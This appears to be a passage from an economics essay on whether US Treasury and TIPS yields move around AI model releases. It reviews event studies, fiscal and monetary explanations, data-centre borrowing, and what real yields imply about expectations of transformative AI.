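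Yields on both ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS fell around AI model releases, starting 10 to 15 trading days beforehand. In simple averages, the decline exceeded ten basis points at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks after the release.

Andrews and Farboodi ran two main tests of how easily chance could produce such a fall. In the permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days from the same years, repeated the whole calculation 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates gave a result at least as extreme. This test assumes that companies choose release dates more or less at random within a year. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the pattern of release dates and sliding the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs so much data after the last release it includes that it can use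 only 22 of the 30 dates, which makes it less likely to detect a real effect.

They tested twelve yields, and one could easily look unusual by luck, so they compared the most extreme of the twelve with the most extreme result from the random or shifted dates. The table gives the resulting p-values, each the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. It also splits the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters became more or less optimistic about the pace of AI.

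| Releases | Window on either side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 days | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 days | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | 15 days | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 that brought the forecast forward | 30 days | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 15 days | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 that pushed the forecast back | 30 days | 0.744 | 1.000 |

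For all 30 releases together, only one of the four results is significant at the usual 5% level. That result is borderline, because testing two windows makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value to allow for this, which raises 0.039 to 0.078.

The longer windows give weaker results partly because they include more unrelated news. Suppose yields typically move by 40 basis points over 12 weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. Only about 13 windows of that length fit into the sample without overlapping, so averaging would reduce the noise to 11 basis points at best, which is about the size of the fall in yields. With windows half as long, the noise could be as low as five or six basis points.

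### Faster and slower progress

A new model can disappoint, so Andrews and Farboodi used the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system to separate good news from bad. They compared the forecast 15 trading days before each release with the forecast 15 days after. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13.

Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward. For these, the permutation test is significant with both windows, and the combined p-value is 0.014. Around the other 13, yields moved no more than around random dates.

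A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other do not prove that the groups differ. A more direct test is to rank all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compare the rankings. With 15-day windows, the rank correlation for the 10-year TIPS yield is 0.61, so yields tended to fall most when the forecast date moved forward most. The corrected p-value for all twelve yields is 0.003. With 30-day windows, the correlation for the same yield drops to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.441. The link is strong over about six weeks around a release but not detectable over about twelve weeks.

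If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the 13 releases classed as bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. The Metaculus question they used asks when an AI will pass a particular set of tests, but investors may care about other things, such as how capable AI will eventually become. Another Metaculus question asks whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. That probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the 17, so both groups were good news by this measure, though the 13 were less so.

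This explanation rests on very little data. From autumn 2023 onwards, forecasters put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%, so their estimate had almost no room to rise. Eleven of the 13 releases came later, in 2024 and 2025, so these forecasts cannot show whether most of the releases were good or bad news.

### Whether other events explain the fall

Some of the windows include large shocks unrelated to AI. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. Investors responded by buying safe bonds, which pushed yields down. Someone relying on a simple comparison would attribute that fall to the new models.

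Another example involves AI itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and technology shares crashed a week later. Forexlive's *The DeepSeek fallout is so big that it's hitting macro* (2025) described a rush into safe assets and a new expectation that companies would spend less on chips and power, both of which would lower yields. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash three days after the crash, and OpenAI released o3-mini a day later. The regression counts the day of the crash as part of the run-up to both releases, although DeepSeek had caused the crash.

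Andrews and Farboodi checked whether a few such events drive their results. Leaving out any single date changes little. Leaving out two or three never reverses the fall in yields around the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward, but some combinations make it statistically insignificant. The fall also appears whether the data stop at the end of 2023, 2024 or 2025. At longer maturities, it remains significant after they control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

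To allow for companies timing their releases around other events, they also drew random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, inflation reports, job reports, retail sales reports or Treasury auctions. The fall in long-maturity yields around the 17 releases was still unusually large compared with changes around those dates.

Neither the S&P 500 index nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the releases, and trading in Treasury bonds was no heavier than usual. The result for share prices is puzzling, because news important enough to move government bond yields should also move the shares of the main supplier of AI chips. But share prices swing much more than bond yields, so 30 dates may be too few to reveal a moderate effect.

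The repeated falls are also odd. Investors who expected good news from the next release would already have bought bonds, so yields should fall only when a release beats their expectations, and should rise about as often when one falls short. The steady fall over 30 releases could be luck. Otherwise, either investors were repeatedly surprised in the same direction, or yields drifted back up between releases as expected progress failed to appear.

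### What the fall would mean in a simple model

Both explosive growth and extinction risk raise yields in the standard theory, so a fall suggests that investors came to expect less of one or the other. More uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, through precautionary saving. To tell these apart, Andrews and Farboodi used forward rates. They assumed that AI affects long-run growth only after an initial period of ten years. For a forward rate that covers the m years after that period, their model gives

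change in forward rate ≈ Δδ + θΔg − ½θ²mΔVar

Here δ is the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs more money. As before, g is expected growth, Var is the variance of long-run growth, and Δ is the change around a release. Changes in δ and g shift all these forward rates equally, but more uncertainty about long-run growth would lower distant forward rates the most.

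Forward rates derived from TIPS fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points around a release, relative to other dates. Only 1.3% of random sets of dates produced a lower figure. The fall was almost the same at every horizon from 11 to 20 years, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. If the whole fall came from extreme outcomes, their yearly probability dropped by 0.098 points per release. If it came from growth, the drop in expected yearly growth is the fall in rates divided by θ. Andrews and Farboodi set θ to 2, which gives 0.049 points. With θ at 0.5, close to the average of the survey estimates by Chow and colleagues, the drop would be about 0.2 points.

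These small changes would add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth over all 30 releases. If investors expected growth of about 2% when ChatGPT appeared, they would now expect about 0.5%.

The other reading, that the yearly probability of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points, is no easier to believe. That probability would have had to be at least 2.93% in November 2022, which amounts to at least a 59% chance within 30 years. Investors would have had to think extinction or unlimited abundance more likely than not before most of them had heard of ChatGPT, and then largely drop the idea while AI improved rapidly.

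Multiplying by 30 also exaggerates the totals because the release windows overlap. OpenAI, xAI and Google released GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro within a week in November 2025, so their windows cover nearly the same days, and adding the three changes counts most of the movement three times. With 30 days on either side of each release, the average trading day in the sample falls within more than two windows. Removing the double counting might halve the totals, but a drop of 0.7 points in expected growth would still be hard to explain. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call some of the model's assumptions implausible and look for other explanations.

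### Ruling out extinction as the only cause

One part of the simple reading can be tested without assuming a value for θ. As with chip shares and other shares, the risk of extinction does not affect the ratio between the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS bond that mature on the same day. If the two cost $40 and $60, and investors come to believe there is a further 10% chance of extinction before that day, the prices fall to $36 and $54, but their ratio is still two thirds. The prospect of extreme abundance does not change the ratio either.

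Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to TIPS around AI releases. The change was small for short maturities, became marginally significant at nine years, and was clearer for longer maturities. A lower chance of extinction or extreme abundance therefore cannot be the only reason yields fell.

The most natural explanation for the change in the ratio is that investors expected lower long-run inflation, which makes fixed dollar payments more valuable. But lower expected inflation cannot explain why TIPS yields also fell, so something else must have changed too. A lower chance of extinction could account for part of the fall in yields that both kinds of bond share.

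### Closed and open-weight models

All the models in the main sample are closed, so people can use them only through the company that made them. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open-weight models released between November 2022 and August 2025.

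Yields fell around the releases of closed models and rose around those of open models. The table shows how much 30-year yields had changed 15 trading days after a release, compared with 15 trading days before it. The ranges cover estimates for the days up to the 15th trading day after the release.

| Bond | Closed releases | Open-weight releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury | −13 to −18 basis points | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
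| TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

The effect on yields is close to zero when both kinds of model are counted together. If investors were lowering their growth forecasts a little with every advance in AI, open-weight models should have lowered yields too, since the technology is similar. Björkegren suggests that investors may instead care about who gains from AI. An open-weight model lets many companies build their own products, so they may borrow and invest more, which would raise yields.

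The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. For ordinary 30-year bonds, the p-values for the rise range from 0.04 to 0.08, and in several robustness checks it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The difference between the two groups is more robust, but the releases often come close together. For example, OpenAI released an open-weight model on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. To separate a rise caused by one from a fall caused by the other in those weeks, the regression has to rely on how yields behaved around other releases.

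Closed models also tend to be more capable than open ones, and Chinese companies are more likely to publish their models' weights. Björkegren split the releases by the model's performance, by its distance from the best model of the day and, for open models, by country of origin. None of these factors explained the changes in yields as well as openness did.

Björkegren also found no clear link between yield moves and the direction of the Metaculus forecast, which conflicts with the split that Andrews and Farboodi report. Differences between the samples may explain the disagreement. If good news about closed models lowers yields and good news about open models raises them, mixing the two would hide both effects. When Björkegren looked at closed models alone, yields fell more around releases that brought the forecast forward, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. Andrews and Farboodi later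 added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, nearly all of them open-weight, and still found that yields fell around releases that brought the forecast forward, though with weaker statistical support.

### Safer government debt

There are several explanations for how yields could fall while investors expect more growth from AI. In Maresca's 2026 model, the people who price safe bonds do not share in the gains, and in Caballero's, the gains go to wealthy people who save much of them. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by the economist Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, proposes a third explanation, that Treasury bonds are not perfectly safe and growth makes them safer.

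The argument starts from the federal budget, where faster economic growth raises tax revenue but not most spending. Medicare enrollment depends on how many people turn 65, and Social Security payments to current retirees rise with prices rather than wages. The Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb imply that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for ten years, the government loses $572 billion in revenue and saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending, which is set by existing law. Faster growth has the opposite effect and leaves more money to repay bondholders.

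Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. This assumes that real interest rates rise roughly one for one with growth in the long run. If real rates did not rise, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. They say nominal yields would fall by about 70 basis points if investors fully took this into account, although elsewhere in the same essay they put the fall at 101 basis points.

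These figures make the movements around AI releases much easier to believe. An earlier version of the study covered 17 releases in 2023 and 2024, and the 10-year yield fell by an average of nine basis points per release over 15 days. At 70 basis points for each 0.1 percentage points of growth, investors would have raised their forecast of yearly growth by only 0.013 points per release, or about 0.2 points in total.

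If AI news makes Treasury bonds safer, credit default swaps on US debt, which insure against a government default, should become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year swaps, apart from some unusual movements early in the window around releases that brought the forecast forward. Yields on five-year bonds did fall, so a difference in maturity between the swaps and the bonds cannot explain the result.

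Flat swap prices do not settle the matter, because a government can let inflation reduce the value of its debt without defaulting. Lustig, Kung and Paron divide their predicted fall of 101 basis points into 39 from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower term premium and 17 from a higher convenience yield, the return that investors give up to hold an especially safe and easily sold asset. None of the three is a default premium. In slides for the Hoover Institution, Lustig (2026) contrasts this with Britain in September 2022, when the government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. British yields rose during the announcement, and the price of default insurance also rose.

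The division also fits the size of the fall in real yields. Lower expected inflation reduces the yields on ordinary Treasuries but not on TIPS, so under this division TIPS yields should fall by at most about three fifths as much as ordinary yields. In Björkegren's estimates for closed models, they fall by a little over half as much. Other explanations that combine lower inflation with lower real rates would fit equally well.

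Corporate bonds provide another test of the fiscal explanation. If good news about AI makes government debt safer but does less for companies, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should widen. Andrews and Farboodi found that it narrowed slightly around releases that brought the forecast forward, though not significantly, and widened around those that pushed it back. Lustig, Kung and Paron report a tiny widening for the safest companies around the earlier 17 releases. This evidence counts only weakly against the fiscal explanation, because good news about AI could also make companies safer, which would hide the change in government debt.

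A stronger objection, based on research by two of the same economists, is that this explanation requires a very large improvement in the budget. Investors do react to fiscal news. In *America's Risky Debt*, Lustig (2026) describes them selling Treasury bonds after bad news and paying less than before for the bonds' safety. In *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?*, Gomez Cram, Kung and Lustig (2025) measured the reaction to official cost estimates for new laws and found that a lasting rise in the deficit of 1% of GDP raised the 10-year yield by 6.75 basis points. To lower the yield by nine basis points through the same channel, a release would have to convince investors that the deficit would be permanently lower by about 1.3% of GDP. Over 17 releases, this adds up to more than 20% of GDP, several times the whole deficit. Investors might react more strongly to growth than to an ordinary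 tax change, because growth improves the budget more with each passing decade, but there is a very large gap between the required improvement and the actual deficit.

The fiscal explanation also depends on what politicians do with the money. Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003 and used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years, as Lustig, Kung and Paron acknowledge. Investors who expect Congress to do this again have little reason to pay more for bonds when growth prospects improve.

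Even if the explanation is right, safer debt can lower yields only until the extra return that investors demand for fiscal risk is gone. That might offset the effect of a modest rise in expected growth, but it could not offset a real rate of 31%, which is what the Ramsey rule gives if growth of 30% a year is certain.

Investors may also have been considering how the Federal Reserve would respond to AI. In February 2026, after the last model release in the study, US yields fell to their lowest level of the year amid a series of AI breakthroughs. Dolan suggested in *Bonds swept up in leap of faith on AI productivity* that investors expected AI to hold down inflation, allowing the Fed to cut interest rates. Jason Thomas of the investment firm Carlyle disagreed in the same column, arguing that spending on data centres should push real rates up, as investment did in the late 1990s, when short-term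 real rates rose by about three percentage points.

Bad news about AI can also lower yields. In October 2026, 10-year yields fell by about 17 basis points in a week as worries about leading AI companies pushed down technology shares, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles*. One strategist said investors had become less worried that AI companies' borrowing would crowd out demand for Treasury bonds. This is only one week, but it shows why the direction of a change in yields is a poor guide to what investors have learned.

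### Reactions and timelines

When the study first appeared in 2025, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls in yields mainly as a sign of lower growth expectations or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. Marginal Revolution posted the abstract and answered the question in the paper's title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. They leave open whether this news makes investors expect more growth or less.

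The evidence that Treasury yields react to model releases is fairly good, particularly for the 17 releases that brought the forecast forward. It is weaker evidence that investors are thinking about transformative AI, because they would also react to AI that they expected to raise growth by half a percentage point, improve the budget or lower inflation. None of these effects would be transformative in Chow and colleagues' sense.

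A reaction also cannot show when investors expect AI to arrive, because the baseline that drops out of the comparison includes the level of the yearly arrival probability. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in that probability could be a fall from 5% to 4.9% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. Investors who start at 5% see a 79% chance of arrival within 30 years, and those who start at 0.2% see a 6% chance, but yields would change by the same amount.

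Andrews and Farboodi found that real yields fell at all maturities around the 17 releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward, and that they fell most on the shortest bonds. Under the standard theory, real yields on short and medium-term bonds would have risen if the releases had convinced investors that AI would arrive sooner, for example in five years instead of 15.

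## The rise in real yields since 2022 and AI's part in it

The US 30-year real yield has roughly doubled since ChatGPT came out, even though it has tended to fall around AI model releases. It averaged 1.60% in November 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). Four years later, *US-Anleihen* put it at 3.19%.

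| Date | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | −0.42% |
| November 2022 | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.93% |
| May 2025 | 2.62% |
| February 2026 | 2.52% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% |
| 31 July 2026 | 3.03% |
| 23 November 2026 | 3.19% |

The figures up to May 2026 are monthly averages from FRED, and the July figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The yield rose by 3.6 percentage points in all, 2.0 of them before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, at a time when few investors were thinking about AI.

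*30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026) gives a yield of 2.43% for 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The later rise was therefore about 0.8 points in the three years before the war and another 0.8 in the nine months after it began. The same record shows a peak of 2.78% in late March, close to the 2.75% that Halperin quoted that month.

Real yields also rose outside the United States. Britain sold its 50-year bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, and by the end of 2022 its 10-year real yield was −0.2%, though the different maturities make this a rough comparison. Christensen and Rudebusch cite studies of Canada and the euro area as evidence that the natural rate has risen in many countries. The rise abroad counts against purely American causes, such as the US budget, but not against AI, which investors would expect to affect every rich economy.

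### The autumn fall in AI shares

Nominal Treasury yields reached their highest levels in more than two decades in early October 2026, then fell as investors sold AI shares. On one day that month, the 10-year yield dropped by more than 17 basis points, which Financial Express' *US Treasury yields crash below 5% as AI fears hit stocks* calls the largest one-day fall since 10 March 2023, the day Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. On 5 November, chip shares fell by almost 9% and Treasury yields by up to nine basis points. Bloomberg's *Treasuries Soar as Tech-Stock Selloff Lures Investors to Havens* explains that investors had lost faith in AI infrastructure spending and expected a weaker economy to need fewer interest rate rises.

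The fall did not last, and the 10-year nominal yield rose from about 4.85% on 5 November back to 5.15% on 13 November, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). Real yields were higher at the end of the autumn than at the start. The Treasury sold 10-year TIPS at a yield of 2.65% in September and 2.90% on 19 November, the highest at such an auction since 2002.

Hopes of explosive growth may have been holding real yields up, even though yields fell for only a week or two when investors sold AI shares. Those investors were mainly worried about whether spending on data centres would pay off in the next few years, and they could have kept the same view of what AI might do by 2050.

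### Monetary policy and the war

During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve bought large amounts of government debt, including much of the small TIPS market. In *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, Richter (2026) argues that these purchases pushed the 30-year real yield below zero, and that the yield rose sharply when the Fed slowed them at the end of 2021 and later began to shrink its holdings. The Fed was also raising its policy rate in 2022. This timing makes monetary policy the best explanation for the two-percentage-point rise that came before ChatGPT's release.

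Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the 2026 rise in real yields mostly to the inflation shock from the war, along with heavier borrowing by the government and companies. At first sight, the data contradict the inflation explanation. Mint's *Inflation isn't causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) reports that the 10-year nominal yield had risen by 0.83 percentage points since the day before the war, with 0.76 of those points coming from the real yield. Expected inflation over ten years had risen only from 2.26% to 2.34%.

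The war could still have raised real yields. Investors who trust the Fed to bring inflation back down will expect higher policy rates instead of lasting inflation, and higher policy rates raise real yields. By late November, investors put the chance of a December rate rise at about 95%.

Comparing maturities gives a rough check on the role of monetary policy, which should mostly affect rates over the next few years. Between 4 August and 23 November 2026, the 5-year real yield rose by 0.44 points and the 30-year yield by only 0.23, as one would expect if investors were preparing for rate rises. Since the end of 2022, however, the 10-year real yield has risen by about 1.2 points, while the forward rate for the 20 years after that has risen by about 1.8 points, from 1.6% to 3.4%. Monetary policy cannot easily explain a rise in rates for the 2040s, so the term premium, government debt and AI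 are more plausible causes of that rise.

### The term premium and government debt

Economists estimate the term premium by using a model to forecast short-term rates over the life of a bond and treating the rest of the yield as the premium. Any error in the forecast therefore becomes an error in the premium. The estimate Mint quotes for 10-year bonds fell from 0.90 percentage points on 17 August 2026 to 0.73 two weeks later.

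Mint's article attributes much of the year's rise in yields to the premium, but Econbrowser's *The Change in 10 Year Yields* (2026) attributes most of the early rise to higher expected real rates. The 10-year TIPS yield rose by 22 basis points between 27 February and 30 April, with 15 coming from expected real rates and about seven from premiums.

Government debt can raise both the premium and expected rates. The US government owes $40 trillion and sells more than $230 billion of 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds every quarter. Private investors, who care more about price than central banks do, now own about 75% of Treasury debt, up from roughly 50% ten years ago.

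Estimates of how much government borrowing raises interest rates differ by about a factor of ten. Thomas Laubach found in 2009 that long-term real rates rise by about 25 basis points when the projected deficit rises by 1% of GDP. Courtney Wiegand's 2025 estimate for the 10-year nominal yield is 2.3 basis points. Laubach compared successive official budget projections, while Wiegand measured how yields moved when Congress took formal steps on the budget.

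### Tracing the natural rate

Christensen and Rudebusch tried to estimate how much of the rise came from news about the budget, AI and monetary policy. They used the natural rate instead of the yield itself, to exclude premiums and short-run policy.

Their four models all start from TIPS prices. Each model summarises yields at all maturities with a few numbers that change from day to day. It estimates from past data how those numbers usually change, and uses this to forecast the short-term real rate for any future date. The average forecast for five to ten years ahead is the estimate of the natural rate, because today's booms and slumps should be over by then. Two models also use ordinary Treasury yields, and one of these adds surveys of professional forecasters. The other two use only the prices of individual TIPS, so a wrong assumption about inflation cannot distort them.

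Averaged over the four models, the natural rate rose by 1.16 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. Survey data show a similar rise of about one point, measured by subtracting forecasters' long-run inflation forecast from their forecast of the Fed's policy rate.

Christensen and Rudebusch then listed 52 dates with news about the federal budget, such as official cost estimates, surprise deals and election results. For AI, they used 26 dates of major model releases, following Andrews and Farboodi. They added up the changes in the natural rate from the day before each event to the day after, and did the same for the Fed's policy meetings.

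| Model | Total rise | Around budget news | Around AI releases | Around Fed meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS and ordinary Treasuries | 96 basis points | 17 | −27 | −31 |
| TIPS, ordinary Treasuries and surveys | 147 | 34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS only | 123 | 18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS only, adjusted for ease of trading | 100 | 21 | −23 | −6 |
| Average | 116 | 23 | −28 | −23 |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, but this estimate is not statistically significant. Christensen and Rudebusch think it is probably too high, because they were generous in choosing which budget events to include. AI releases and Fed meetings were both associated with a lower natural rate. On all other days, the rate rose by a total of roughly 1.4 percentage points. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle and suggest looking for global causes, such as Asian exporters and oil producers buying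 fewer Western assets.

The result for Fed meetings is surprising, because Sebastian Hillenbrand found that nearly all of the long decline in yields before 2021 took place in the three days around those meetings. But it does not rule out monetary policy as a cause, because an inflation report that makes investors expect higher policy rates moves yields on the day of the report, which may be weeks before the next meeting.

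The short windows around AI releases avoid much of the unrelated news that affects Andrews and Farboodi's longer windows. They exclude the DeepSeek crash of January 2025, for example, although the GPT-4 window still includes the first trading day after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Christensen and Rudebusch report that no one or two dates explain the fall. In these windows, the TIPS forward rate for years five to ten fell by 63 basis points in total, more than twice as much as the natural rate over the same horizon. More than half of the fall was therefore in term and liquidity premiums, not in expected real rates.

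Even so, the study cannot show that AI has lowered real rates overall. Investors may learn more about AI from company results, or from watching people use it, than from release dates. The data end in September 2025, before the latest rise in yields. The models also cover only the next ten years, so they would not capture a growing belief that AI will transform the economy in the 2040s. Because they are fitted to decades of ordinary growth, they might register an expected break with the past as a higher term premium.

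### Borrowing for data centres

AI can raise rates most directly through companies' spending. Companies announce their spending plans mostly in quarterly results, so a study of model releases also misses this effect. Wachter and Wachter collected capital spending figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from company filings and forecasts.

| Year | Spending by the five firms | Relative to US GDP |
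|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. Firms fund some of their AI investment from profits, but they also borrow heavily. According to The Straits Times, companies with good credit ratings, led by large technology firms, had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds in 2026 by October, 29% more than a year earlier.

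A firm that expects a data centre to return 15% a year will borrow at 5% or 6%, whether or not anyone expects explosive growth. This borrowing raises the interest rate until other borrowers drop out or people save more. Paying for the data centre from profits has a similar effect, since the firm could have lent that money instead.

The effect on yields is probably modest. Between 2022 and 2026, the five firms' spending grew by 1.8% of GDP. If this increase affects yields as much as a lasting government deficit of the same size, Wiegand's estimate implies a rise of four basis points and Laubach's implies 45. The true figure could be lower, because the firms also build and borrow abroad, or higher, because many other companies are investing in AI. But even 45 basis points is less than a third of the rise since November 2022.

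The part of AI's effect on yields that comes from data centres belongs in the baseline yield. An investor would be wrong to conclude from it that the market had shortened its AI timelines.

### What the spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter use the same spending to infer what technology firms believe. A profit-maximising firm keeps building until the last data centre earns only its required return. If AI becomes more productive, more data centres earn at least that return, and in their model the capital a firm wants rises in proportion to productivity.

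They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced equipment that had worn out. With a quarter of it wearing out each year, the firms then owned $620 billion of capital. Their spending for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which has to pay for both new capital and replacements. This makes sense only if the desired stock of capital, and so the productivity of AI, has risen by a factor of

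(2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

Because AI makes up about 3% of the economy at first, such a jump raises GDP by only 5% by 2030. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. The spending data do not determine these chances, and the 50% figure represents maximum uncertainty. One more jump would bring the total gain to 20%, and two, which Wachter and Wachter call the singularity, would bring it to 58%. Even the singularity would add an average of 8.3% a year to growth, far less than the 30% in Chow and colleagues' definition.

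They derive their figure of 7% for long-term growth from share prices, by adding an assumed equity premium of 5% to the 30-year real yield of 2.7% and subtracting the dividend yield of 1.1%. With a premium of 3%, the result would be less than 5%. The 7% is a growth rate for the AI sector, and the whole economy approaches it only as AI's share of it grows. If no further jumps occur by 2030, they expect AI to have raised GDP by about 30% by 2050, or 1% a year.

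The simple Ramsey rule, with ρ = 1% and θ = 1, gives a real rate of 8% when growth is 7%, but in Wachter and Wachter's model the safe rate rises by only half a point. Growth in their model comes in rare jumps, with a 4% chance each year after 2030, and investors want safe bonds in case the next jump doesn't come. If investors' risk aversion were 1 instead of 3, the safe rate would rise by almost two points. Faster growth would also make US government debt safer, which Wachter and Wachter think could cancel 20 to 40 basis points of the rise in Treasury yields.

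So the net effect on Treasury yields could be as small as 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, too small to detect within a rise of 1.6 points. Bond yields are therefore consistent with technology firms' spending even if bondholders are as optimistic as the firms, though they may well be less optimistic. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each firm builds as if it will win most of the market.

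### The view that AI lowers the natural rate

Federal Reserve policymakers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower real interest rates. In February 2026, Governor Michael Barr argued that AI would raise the natural rate, because firms will want more capital and households that expect higher wages will save less. He had already raised his estimate of the long-run rate slightly for this reason. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, then a governor, argued that AI lowers production costs and so holds down inflation, an effect Warsh called "structurally disinflationary", and that the Fed could therefore keep real rates lower without the economy overheating.

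This argument works better for inflation than for the natural rate. A sudden improvement in supply lets a central bank cut rates for a while. But the natural rate is a long-run rate, and it falls only if people want to save more or firms want to invest less. In 2026, demand also rose before supply did. The Straits Times reports that orders for computer chips were adding to inflation.

The fall in the natural rate around AI releases is the best evidence for Warsh and Miran's view. Christensen and Rudebusch list that view as one possible explanation for the fall, along with precautionary saving and safer government debt, but they find no support for any of the three in broader data such as saving rates or surveys of expected inflation.

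### The latest yield with two baselines

The inversion formula's estimate depends heavily on what caused the rise. If the prospect of transformative AI explains all of the rise since November 2022, the baseline is 1.6%, and a yield of 3.19% implies a 38% chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years. If the 0.76 points since the start of the war have nothing to do with transformative AI, the baseline rises to 2.36% and the chance falls to 22%. If the term premium, government debt and borrowing for data centres also explain the other 0.83 points, the formula gives zero.
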